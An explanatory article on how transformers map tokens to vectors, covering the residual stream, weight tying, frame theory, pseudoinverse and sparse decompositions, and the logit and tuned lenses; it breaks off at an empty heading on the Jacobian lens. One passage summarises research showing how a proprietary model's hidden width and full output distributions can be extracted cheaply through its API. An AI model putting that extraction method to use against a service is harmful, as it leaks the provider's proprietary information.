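# Reading, Steering and Connecting Transformers Through Their Token Vectors

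## How a transformer turns tokens into vectors and back

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, such as GPT-2, Llama and Claude. Given the beginning of a text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It does all of its arithmetic on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, so it has to convert text into vectors and back. Both conversions use a table that holds one vector for each piece of text in the model's vocabulary.

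A model normally uses these token vectors at its input and output. Interpretability researchers, who study a network's internal numbers to work out what it computes, also use them to interpret the vectors in the middle of the model. Those vectors have no labels, but each token vector belongs to a known word or word fragment, so a researcher can check which token vectors an unlabelled vector resembles. The same comparison has led to methods for steering a model while it runs and for carrying information from one model into another.

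### Tokens, vocabulary and width

Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Each token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, and rare ones are split into several. Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models built for research, share a vocabulary of 50,688 entries. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) count 28,000 of these as full words or the beginnings of words. The rest are continuation pieces, so many of the entries in any such vocabulary are fragments that mean little on their own.

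Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d the width of the model, which is the number of entries in each of its internal vectors. Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has V = 32,000 and d = 4,096, or nearly eight tokens per dimension. The smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has V = 50,257 and d = 768, or about 65 tokens per dimension. Wider models have lower ratios, but V is several times d in all of these models.

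### One token's way through the model

Take the text "The capital of France is" and follow its last token. The model first looks up the row for "is" in its input matrix E, which has V rows and d columns. That row, written as a column vector e, is the token's input embedding. It is the same vector whether "is" stands in a recipe or in a statute, because the lookup takes no account of the surrounding text. (GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the position in the text. Llama 2 brings position in later, inside the attention step.)

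The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each layer computes two vectors of width d and adds them to what it received:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell, \qquad h_0 = e$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention module, $m_\ell$ is the output of its feed-forward module, and $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer ℓ and at this position in the text. The running total is called the residual stream. Because the layers only add to it, the last activation is the sum of the input embedding and every layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. For Llama 2 7B, this sum has 65 terms.

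*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, treats this stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it through one matrix and writes back through another. What a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative, and the paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Space in the stream is limited because many units share it. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 units per dimension have already been able to write to it. In models with a large width, however, Elhage and colleagues found that the input embeddings and output vectors lie mostly within a relatively small fraction of the dimensions.

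They also point out that the stream has no privileged basis. If we rotated every activation, and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, the model would behave exactly as before (normalisation complicates this slightly). An individual coordinate of an activation therefore need not mean anything in particular. But rotation preserves inner products. If $R$ is a rotation, then $(Ru)^\top(Rh) = u^\top h$, so a token vector $u$ matches an activation $h$ equally well before and after. This is a large part of why token vectors are useful as reference points.

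After the last layer the model normalises the activation. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their spread and applies learned scaling factors and offsets; Llama 2 only divides by the root mean square and rescales. Call the result h. The model multiplies it by the output matrix U, which again has one row per token:

$$s = Uh, \qquad s_t = u_t^\top h$$

The row $u_t$ is the output vector of token t, and its inner product with h is that token's score. Most papers call the scores logits. A score is high when h points in a similar direction to the token's output vector, and it also grows with the length of either. The softmax function then turns the V scores into probabilities:

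$$p_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with scores 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The model predicts the next token at every position, not only the last. At "of", for example, it computes a distribution for the token after "The capital of". So each position starts with a vector for its own token and must end with one suited to scoring the next token.

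### What attention and feed-forward layers add

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each attention module has several heads, which independently add their results to the stream. Textbooks usually describe a head with four matrices (query, key, value and output). Elhage and colleagues multiply these in pairs to get two matrices with separate functions.

With $h_i$ as the vector that the head receives at position i, the first matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, settles which positions attend to which. The head computes $h_i^\top W_{QK} h_j$ for the current position and for each earlier one, divides by the square root of the head's size, and applies a softmax over the positions. The outcome is a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The second matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, settles what gets copied:

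$$\text{output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j$$

In the example, a head at "is" might give most of its weight to "France" and copy information that later layers can use to arrive at "Paris". One matrix determines where a head attends and the other determines what it copies, so one could change either without changing the other. Each matrix is d by d but is the product of two thinner matrices whose shared inner dimension is often 64 or 128, so any one head can carry only a small part of an activation. Implementations never compute these products, since that would waste a great deal of computation. Elhage and colleagues used them to analyse toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward modules, but the algebra of a single head holds for models of any size.

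The feed-forward module works on each position separately. Leaving out constant terms, one can write it as a sum over n pairs of vectors:

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(k_i^\top h)\, v_i$$

The module matches its input h against each key $k_i$, and the function φ suppresses negative matches (the simplest version sets them to zero). The result is the weight on the value $v_i$ that the module adds to the stream. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 key-value pairs in each of its 12 layers. Llama 2 multiplies this weight by a second match, but it also adds up weighted values. These modules hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, with $8d^2$ per layer compared with $4d^2$ for attention.

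Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested whether the keys respond to patterns people would recognise. They took a 16-layer model trained on text from Wikipedia, drew ten keys at random from each layer, and collected the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each key. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key, with an average of 3.6. A key in the first layer responded to texts that end in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to texts about television shows that shared no wording. Repeated words or phrases were the dominant patterns in layers 1 to 9, and topics became more prominent in the layers above. The test was lenient because each key had only one annotator, who looked for patterns only in its best matches. It also provides little evidence about how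 a key responds to text that matches it moderately well.

A single pair rarely decides a layer's output, so reading values one by one may not reveal what the layer produces. On 4,000 other pieces of text, between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 pairs in a layer were active at once. In at least about 68% of cases, the top token for the layer's whole output was not the top token of any one of its values.

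### Tied and untied matrices

E and U have the same shape, so a model can use one matrix for both. This is called weight tying, and GPT-2 uses it. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. Model size explains much of this pattern, because tying reduces a small model's parameter count by a much larger fraction. The two matrices make up 73% of all parameters in Pythia-70M, but only 9% in Pythia-2.8B.

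The output step predicts the next token, so it isn't the input step in reverse, and tying the two matrices is less natural than it may look. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, in which the score of token s after token t is $u_s^\top e_t$. At best, this model approximates how often s follows t, so the output vector for "Obama" should match the input embedding for "Barack". If the matrices are tied, the score becomes $e_s^\top e_t$, which is symmetric, so "Barack" after "Obama" scores as high as "Obama" after "Barack". In a real tied model, the layers have to undo this symmetry.

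A shared matrix thus has two jobs, and in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) tested which one shapes it more. They compared the tied matrix of OLMo-1B with the separate input and output matrices of a later, untied version of the same model. Coordinates in separately trained models do not correspond, so they first fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other, then averaged the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors. The tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.719 to the untied output matrix and 0.525 to the untied input matrix. Comparing GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) with Pythia-2.8B (untied) gave 0.637 for the output matrix and 0.507 for the input matrix. The two OLMo versions were trained on different editions of the training data, but that difference affects both comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

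The likely cause is how training adjusts the vectors. After each prediction, the gradient for the output vector $u_t$ is $(p_t - y_t)h$, where $y_t$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Each prediction therefore corrects every output vector in the vocabulary, while an input embedding gets a correction only when its token occurs in the current batch of text. Lopardo and colleagues retrained the tied OLMo-1B and found that about 70% of the training signal over the first 1,000 steps came from the output side.

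They then multiplied the input side's gradients by five to see whether the matrix would shift. It shifted slightly in the expected direction. After 10,000 steps, its similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Other scaling factors showed the same trend. With one training run per setting, differences this small are weak evidence about what causes the lean towards the output role. The lean itself is much better supported, because it appears in more than one model family.

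In an untied model, "the vector for France" is an ambiguous label because it could mean the token's input embedding or its output vector. In the untied OLMo-1B, these two vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.012, so they are nearly perpendicular. Even the best linear map between the two sets raises this only to 0.574. The relations among words are more similar across the two sets than the vectors themselves are. In Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, Papadimitriou and Prince found that both sets arrange words by similarity of meaning early in training, and that the correlation between the sets then declines as training continues.

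### From the last activation to all the others

The last activation can be read by its match with token vectors, because that is how the model itself gets from h to a prediction. Every earlier activation has the same width and sits in the same running sum, and so do the values that feed-forward layers add. If one sets the final normalisation aside, the scores split up in the same way as the sum does:

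$$Uh_L = Ue + \sum_\ell U a_\ell + \sum_\ell U m_\ell$$

Each term on the right is a list of V scores, one per token. So it may be possible to interpret a middle layer's activation, or even a single vector from the weights, by looking at which tokens get the highest scores. The algebra guarantees that this list exists and gives the term's direct contribution to the prediction, but not that the list will make sense to a person or that later layers use the vector in the way its top tokens suggest. A model could keep its intermediate results in quite different coordinates and convert them at the end. Keeping to one set of coordinates is easier because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, but only experiments can show whether trained models do so.

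The first evidence came in 2020 with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to GPT-2's middle-layer activations as if they came from the last layer. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) read feed-forward values in the same way. Later that year, *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the reading to the keys and the attention matrices, and so to all the weights. The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by its layer's average effect on the last layer before applying the output matrix. Anthropic announced it in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it in full.

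## What it means to use more token vectors than dimensions

In the smallest GPT-2, the output matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, so most of the scores are determined by the others. Having more token vectors than dimensions also means that an activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways. Anyone who reads an activation as a list of tokens has to deal with both facts, and the methods in this field differ largely in how they do so.

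A toy model with three tokens and two dimensions is enough to show the algebra. Its output vectors are

$$u_{\text{red}} = (1, 0), \qquad u_{\text{round}} = (0, 1), \qquad u_{\text{apple}} = (0.8, 0.6)$$

and the activation is h = (0.8, 0.6), which happens to equal the output vector of "apple". All of these vectors have length 1.

### Many sums for one activation

A basis of a d-dimensional space has exactly d vectors, and every point in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. Red and round form a basis here: the only way to build h from these two is 0.8 of red plus 0.6 of round. Once apple joins the set, the uniqueness is gone. Apple is itself 0.8 of red plus 0.6 of round, so one can trade any amount a of apple for the same amount of that mixture:

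$$h = 0.8(1-a)\,u_{\text{red}} + 0.6(1-a)\,u_{\text{round}} + a\,u_{\text{apple}}$$

Every value of a gives h exactly. With a = 0, the sum uses only red and round, and with a = 1, it uses only apple. With a = 3, it is three times apple, minus 1.6 times red, minus 1.2 times round. The toy model has one such free number. If its output vectors span the whole space, a real model has V − d free numbers, or 49,489 for the smallest GPT-2.

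Mathematicians call a set of vectors overcomplete, or a redundant frame, if it spans a space and has more vectors than it needs to do so. In a finite number of dimensions, a frame is any set that spans the space (*Cross Frame Potential*, 2022). Frames are a standard tool of signal processing, where engineers add the redundancy on purpose. *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (Morgenshtern and Bölcskei, 2011) works through an example much like the toy model, with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If the signal's inner product with the third vector is lost, a receiver can still rebuild the signal from the other two inner products. A language model instead has extra vectors because it needs an output vector for every token it might have to predict.

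### Which score lists can occur

In the toy model, an activation (x, y) scores x on red, y on round and 0.8x + 0.6y on apple, so the apple score follows from the other two. Every possible list of scores therefore lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. The list (1, 0, 0), which would single out red, is not on that plane, because any activation that scores 1 on red and 0 on round must score 0.8 on apple.

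*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves the general version. For any h, Uh is a weighted sum of the d columns of U, so the possible score lists lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. For the smallest GPT-2, this is a 768-dimensional subspace of a 50,257-dimensional space.

This restriction can be measured from outside a model. Finlayson and colleagues collected output probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model with an undisclosed width, and counted how many outputs they needed before new ones were combinations of earlier ones. They estimated the width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in fees. On models with a known width, the same analysis clearly indicated the correct number. Once the slice is known, extracting further outputs also takes fewer calls. For a service with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a width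 of 4,096 and five probabilities per call, they estimate that a complete output takes about 800 calls, compared with at least 20,000 when the slice is unknown.

Softmax loosens the restriction slightly, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. The activation (−1, −2) gives the scores (−1, −2, −2), which are the unreachable scores (1, 0, 0) with 2 subtracted from each. The probabilities are therefore the same, 58% for red and 21% for each of the others. This freedom makes up for one missing dimension, which is all the toy model lacks, but the smallest GPT-2 lacks 49,489.

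A full score list from the last layer therefore contains no more information than the activation. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this to compress model outputs. The difference between the log-probabilities of two tokens equals the difference between their scores, which is a linear function of h, so about d of these differences are enough to recover h up to a linear transformation. The other tens of thousands of scores add no information, although their labels may help a person interpret the activation.

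### Scores and coefficients

The logit lens reports scores, and a token's score does not depend on what else is in the vocabulary. A coefficient is the weight of a token vector in a sum that rebuilds the activation, so it depends on all the other vectors in the sum. The toy activation has one list of scores and infinitely many lists of coefficients, including these:

| Weights | red | round | apple | Resulting sum |
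|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Coefficients, red and round only | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Coefficients, smallest norm | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Coefficients, sparsest | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) |

The smallest-norm coefficients are those with the smallest sum of squares. In the formula with the free number a, this sum is (1 − a)² + a², which is lowest at a = ½. Minimising squares favours many small weights over a few large ones, so this solution spreads h over all three tokens. The sparsest solution uses as few tokens as possible. Both rebuild h exactly, and there is no algebraic reason to prefer either as the true content of the activation.

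Suppose the vocabulary gains a fourth token, "crimson", with the same vector as red. The score of red stays at 0.8, but its smallest-norm coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.24 because the weight on that vector is now split between red and crimson. Real vocabularies contain many near-duplicates, since "red", "Red" and "red" with a leading space are usually separate tokens. A low coefficient may therefore mean only that a token has close neighbours. A high score, in contrast, can overstate a token's contribution. Red scores 0.8 on an activation that is exactly apple because the two vectors overlap.

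### Summing with the scores as weights

The scores in the table add up to twice the activation. To see why, and why this is a special case, write out the sum in which each token vector has its own score as its weight:

$$\sum_t (u_t^\top h)\,u_t = Sh, \qquad S = \sum_t u_t u_t^\top = U^\top U$$

S is the frame operator. Each term $u_t u_t^\top$ is an outer product, a d by d matrix that holds the products of all pairs of entries of $u_t$. For the toy model,

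$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

S maps apple to (1.6, 1.2), which is exactly 2h. It maps red to (1.64, 0.48), which points about 16 degrees away from red, towards apple. The sum for red includes 0.8 times the apple vector because red scores 0.8 on apple, and no other vector in the vocabulary cancels that contribution.

Scoring and summing preserves a vector's direction if and only if the vector is an eigenvector of S with a nonzero eigenvalue. The toy model has two such directions: apple, which S doubles, and the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8), which S leaves unchanged. For every vector to keep its direction, S must be a multiple of the identity matrix, in which case the frame is called tight. Adding a fourth token at (−0.6, 0.8) would make the toy frame tight, with S equal to twice the identity. The scores divided by two could then be used as coefficients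 for any activation. *Time-Frequency Analysis (Lecture Notes)* (2022) makes the general point that, for orthonormal bases and tight frames, expanding a vector in a set is equivalent to rebuilding it from its inner products with that set.

Input embeddings start out nearly perpendicular to one another, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) finds that training largely preserves this, though models with tied matrices have a different structure. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.036, but over a vocabulary of 50,257 such vectors, the squares of one token's overlaps with all the others sum to about 65, while its match with itself contributes 1. If the overlaps are random, they spread evenly over all directions, so S is close to V/d times the identity, and scoring and summing mostly just rescales the vector.

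Trained vectors are less evenly spread than that. Elhage and colleagues found them concentrated in a fraction of the dimensions, and Dar and colleagues cite several studies which found that embedding matrices are not isotropic. They call a matrix isotropic when S is a multiple of the identity, which is the same condition as tightness. S stretches the activation along directions where token vectors are concentrated, so the sum shifts towards those directions.

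### The pseudoinverse and dual vectors

Multiplying by the inverse of S undoes the distortion. Combining that inverse with the summing step gives the pseudoinverse of U:

$$U^+ = (U^\top U)^{-1} U^\top, \qquad U^+ U = I$$

It has d rows and V columns, and it turns the score list of any activation back into that activation. The column that belongs to token t is the token's dual vector, $\tilde u_t = S^{-1} u_t$. For the toy model,

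$$U^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.68 & -0.24 & 0.40 \\ -0.24 & 0.82 & 0.30 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the dual vector of red is (0.68, −0.24), that of round is (−0.24, 0.82), and that of apple is (0.4, 0.3). With these vectors there are two ways to rebuild h exactly:

$$h = \sum_t (u_t^\top h)\,\tilde u_t = \sum_t (\tilde u_t^\top h)\,u_t$$

The left-hand sum keeps the ordinary scores as weights and replaces the token vectors with their duals. The right-hand sum keeps the token vectors and uses dot products with the duals as weights. For h these weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the smallest-norm coefficients from the table. For any frame, the weights from these duals have the smallest norm of all possible representations, as *Frame approximation with bounded coefficients* (2020) states.

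In a tight frame, each dual vector is the token vector divided by a constant. Otherwise, a dual vector points away from its token's neighbours, which is why the second entry for red is negative. The separation is incomplete, since the dual vector of red scores 0.68 on red, −0.24 on round and 0.4 on apple. With a true basis, each dual vector would score 1 on its own token and 0 on the rest. This is impossible with more tokens than dimensions, so for red the pseudoinverse finds the activation whose scores are closest to (1, 0, 0) in the least-squares sense. Its squared error is 0.32, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary output vector of red, which scores 1, 0 and 0.8.

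Morgenshtern and Bölcskei show that a redundant frame has infinitely many sets of dual vectors, and the pseudoinverse gives only one of them. In the toy model, one could instead use (1, 0) for red, (0, 1) for round and the zero vector for apple, which ignores apple's score. All of these sets recover the same activation from a list of scores that an activation produced, but they give different activations for a list that no activation could have produced, such as a 1 for one token and 0 for all others.

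### Semantic bases

Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2024) feed in such lists in *Vocabulary-Defined Semantics*. They wanted to improve in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, and they needed a point in activation space for each possible answer. They start from the idea that the clearest expression of a token at the model's output is a one-hot vector, with 1 for that token and 0 elsewhere. They treat this vector as a list of scores and multiply it by the pseudoinverse of the output matrix. The result is one column of the pseudoinverse, which is the token's dual vector. They call it a semantic basis.

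The name "semantic basis" can mislead, because there are V of these vectors and together they are as overcomplete as the output vectors. Gu and colleagues also describe the semantic bases as equivalent in meaning to the vocabulary labels, but the algebra doesn't support a claim that strong. If U has full rank, the diagonal entries of $UU^+$, which are the scores of the dual vectors on their own tokens, sum to d, so their average is d/V. This average is two thirds in the toy model, but 0.015 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.006 in Qwen2-0.5B, an open model with 151,936 tokens and 896 dimensions that Gu and colleagues also used. Scaling up a dual vector can fix its length but doesn't remove its scores on other tokens.

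Gu and colleagues then replace the model's usual scores with the cosine similarity between the activation and each semantic basis. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors. The inner product of an activation with a dual vector is a smallest-norm coefficient, so the new scores are these coefficients corrected for length. For the toy activation, they are 0.55 for red, 0.35 for round and 1.00 for apple, which separates apple from the others more sharply than the ordinary scores do.

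The two readings can rank different tokens first. For the activation (0.97, 0.24), the ordinary scores are 0.97 for red and 0.92 for apple, but the cosine similarities to the dual vectors are 0.84 for red and 0.92 for apple. Gu and colleagues justify the replacement by citing earlier work that found the activation space locally isotropic, meaning that equal distances in different directions correspond to similar differences in meaning (it is a further assumption that closeness of vectors reflects closeness of meaning). Local isotropy is a property of the activations, but the two readings rank tokens alike in general only if the output vectors form a tight frame and have equal lengths.

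In the last step, a small neural network learns to move the activations of labelled examples towards the semantic basis of the correct answer. Gu and colleagues tested the full method on eight text-understanding datasets with GPT-2, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. They report average improvements ranging from 3% on Llama 3 to 49% on one of the Gemma 2 models. These results show that the whole procedure is useful, but because it includes a trained network, they are weak evidence that dual vectors are better targets than ordinary output vectors. SemAlign, a later method for training one model with signals from another, builds on the same vectors.

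### Why short lists favour the transpose

Dar and colleagues faced a choice between ordinary scores and smallest-norm coefficients when they translated the weights of GPT-2 into tokens. Much of a transformer's work consists of inner products between two vectors, such as an activation and a feed-forward key. One can rewrite any such product in vocabulary space, where each vector has one number per token:

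$$x^\top y = (Ux)^\top \big((U^+)^\top y\big)$$

The left factor holds the scores of x, and the right factor holds the smallest-norm coefficients of y. Their inner product is exact if all entries are kept. But people cannot read 50,257 numbers, so in practice an interpretation lists only the top k tokens for some small k. The exact formula gives no guarantee for these shortened lists.

In the toy model, let x and y both be the apple vector, so that their true inner product is 1. The scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, and the coefficients are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying each score by its coefficient and adding the results gives 0.32 + 0.18 + 0.50 = 1. Keeping only the top entry of each list gives 0.5, because the coefficients place half of the vector on red and round. Using scores for both vectors gives 2 with the full lists and the correct value of 1 with only the top entries.

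Dar and colleagues call the property they want keep-k robust invertibility. Let keep-k be the operation that retains the k largest entries of a list and sets the others to zero. A matrix M, with one row per token, then has the property if

$$\text{keep-}k(Ux)^\top\,\text{keep-}k(My) \approx x^\top y$$

They compared two candidates for M. One gives the smallest-norm coefficients and comes from the pseudoinverse. The other is U itself and gives ordinary scores. (They write the embedding matrix with tokens as columns, so for them U is the transpose, and they describe the choice as one between the pseudoinverse and the transpose.)

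Dar and colleagues tested this on all pairs of 300 random vectors drawn from a normal distribution. With k = 1,000, the cosine similarity between the true and the shortened inner products averaged 0.10 for the pseudoinverse and 0.83 for the transpose. It's not entirely clear what these figures measure. The cosine of two single numbers is always 1 or −1, so if they averaged it pair by pair, 0.83 means the signs agreed in about 92% of pairs, and 0.10 means they agreed in 55%, barely better than chance. On either reading, the transpose does far better.

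Dar and colleagues repeated the comparison in GPT-2 medium with k from 10 to 500, using random vectors, feed-forward values and activations from running text. The transpose did better for random vectors and feed-forward values, and the two were about equal for activations. At much larger k, up to 30,000, the ranking reversed, and the transpose kept a high score only for activations. Some reversal is inevitable, because the pseudoinverse is exact once k reaches V. GPT-2 base behaved like the medium model. In GPT-2 large, the pseudoinverse's results jumped up and down with k, which they could not explain. The pseudoinverse did better than the transpose at most values of k, but they still recommend the transpose there because it is more predictable.

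A likely reason for the advantage at small k is that scores and smallest-norm coefficients emphasise opposite parts of a vector. Scores are large along directions that many token vectors share. The pseudoinverse divides by that overlap, so its largest coefficients tend to reflect directions that few token vectors use. The top 1,000 scores of x and the top 1,000 coefficients of y may then have few tokens in common, which leaves almost nothing when the lists are multiplied. When both lists contain scores, they emphasise the same directions. The transpose is therefore a practical compromise for lists that people read. Dar and colleagues go back to the pseudoinverse where a computer uses the whole list, as when they carry activations from one model to another.

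### Finding a sum of only a few tokens

Apple and nothing else seems the most natural answer for the toy activation, but neither ordinary scores nor smallest-norm coefficients produce it. Getting it requires a sparse decomposition, which uses at most k token vectors whose weighted sum is close to h. Usually the coefficients must also be zero or positive, since a coefficient of −1.6 on red is hard to interpret. In the toy model this limits a to values from 0 to 1, and sparsity then favours a = 1.

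Trying every combination is hopeless for a real vocabulary. There are about 10⁹² ways to choose 25 tokens from 50,257. Pursuit algorithms instead choose one token at a time. The oldest version in common use is matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) spells it out for language models, with stored activations in place of token vectors. For token vectors scaled to length 1 and non-negative coefficients, it runs as follows:

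1. Set the residual r, the part of the activation still to explain, equal to h, and set all coefficients to zero.
2. Compute the score of r on every token vector.
3. Pick the token with the highest score, and stop if no score is positive.
4. Add this score to the token's coefficient, and subtract the score times the token vector from r.
5. Return to step 2 until k steps are complete or r is small enough.

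The original version picks the largest score regardless of its sign. *DeepMP for Non-Negative Sparse Decomposition* (2020) enforces the non-negative rule by setting negative values to zero before picking the best candidate.

For the toy activation, the first scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0. The algorithm picks apple with coefficient 1, which leaves a residual of zero, so the search ends. Red and round also had high scores at the start, but the algorithm doesn't pick them because apple already accounts for the whole activation.

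The algorithm does worse when an activation is 2 of red plus 1 of round, or (2, 1). The scores are 2 for red, 1 for round and 2.2 for apple, so the algorithm starts with apple again and subtracts 2.2 times its vector. This leaves (0.24, −0.32). Red is now the only token with a positive score, and subtracting 0.24 of it leaves (0, −0.32). No positive scores remain, so the algorithm stops with 2.2 of apple, 0.24 of red and an error of 0.32. The error remains because the algorithm subtracted too much of apple in the first step and couldn't add any back.

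Later variants correct this by refitting. *SparseGAN* (2021), a text generator that builds its internal vectors from a few word embeddings, recalculates all the coefficients by least squares after each pick, using the pseudoinverse of the chosen vectors. Most of the literature calls this orthogonal matching pursuit. For (2, 1), refitting apple and red gives 1.67 of apple and 0.67 of red, with no error. Least squares can produce negative coefficients, so a non-negative version has to constrain the fit. Gradient pursuit saves time by moving the chosen tokens' coefficients one step in a direction that reduces the error, instead of solving the least-squares problem in full.

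Even the corrected answer is not the sum that produced the activation. Red with round and apple with red both give (2, 1) exactly, and both use two tokens, so sparsity doesn't distinguish them. Let μ be the largest overlap, in absolute value, between any two of the unit vectors. A standard result in sparse approximation is that if a decomposition has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 terms, no other decomposition has as few, and orthogonal matching pursuit will find it. In the toy model μ is 0.8 and the limit is 1.125, so the guarantee covers a single token, such as apple alone, but no sum of two tokens. A real vocabulary with even one pair of near-duplicates has μ close to 1, so the guarantee again covers only single tokens. Longer decompositions may still be right, but showing this takes evidence beyond the algebra, such as what happens when one removes a token's contribution from the activation.

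In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers use gradient pursuit to approximate an activation as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors, usually for at most 25 tokens. They call the set of all such sums the J-space, and report that the resulting token lists are typically less redundant than lists of the highest-scoring tokens. Once the algorithm has picked one of several similar tokens, the others have little left to match. A token's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it is unrelated to the activation, since a similar token may have taken its place.

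## Reading activations as lists of tokens

Training fits the output matrix U only to the last layer, so anyone who wants token scores for a middle-layer activation has to decide how to handle the layers in between. The main methods for this are called lenses. The three described here all end by applying U but differ in what they do to the activation first. The logit lens leaves it unchanged. The tuned lens applies a map trained to reproduce the model's predictions, and the Jacobian lens applies an average of how the last layer responds to small changes in the middle layer.

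### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020, in a post about GPT-2. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the activation of any layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Doing this at every layer and position gives a grid of score lists, and a person reads the top few tokens in each cell. The method needs no training.

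The last activation is the middle-layer activation plus everything that later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those additions. *U-Space* (2026) points out that this amounts to replacing the later layers with the identity. Little of the sum is missing close to the output, but most of it is missing close to the input, where the activation may also hold information in a form that U isn't suited to read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of positional information in layer 2 that is orthogonal to the output vectors. Strictly, no nonzero activation can be orthogonal to all the output vectors if they span the space, but an activation can score low on every token, and the top of the list is then gibberish.

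The logit lens failed entirely on BLOOM and OPT, two families of open models from 2022, according to earlier work cited in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). The earlier work also found that the lens's readings are biased towards certain tokens, and that the covariance of the activations differs more between layers that are further apart. GPT-2, the model in nostalgebraist's post, seems to be a favourable case.

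In GPT-2, readings lean towards certain tokens partly because the output step adds the same list of scores to every reading. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, found a correlation of 0.66 between these constants and the logarithm of each token's frequency, so they tend to favour common tokens. Removing the constants worsened the typical rank of the correct next token at layer 0 from 43 to 910.

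### The tuned lens

Belrose, Furman and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for the change of coordinates between layers. It gives each layer its own affine map, which consists of a d by d matrix A and a constant vector b:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The model itself stays fixed, and training adjusts only A and b. It minimises the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities p and the lens's probabilities q:

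$$\sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

This is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as q misses tokens that the model considers likely.

The main objection to this training objective is that it rewards the lens for guessing the output, whether or not the activation already contains it. Suppose a prompt asks for the colour of a planet that it only describes, so the model must first work out "Mars" and then "red". A lens gets a better training score if it translates Mars into red straight away. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic report this behaviour in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens. On a prompt with these two steps, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appeared only further down the list, if at all. (They renumber layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way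 through the model.) At the end of a line of poetry, the tuned lens gave whitespace.

They also found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix A is close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from b. When they removed b, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings. Since b is the same for every activation, it can improve the predictions on average but carries no information about what the model is doing with a particular text.

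### The Jacobian lens

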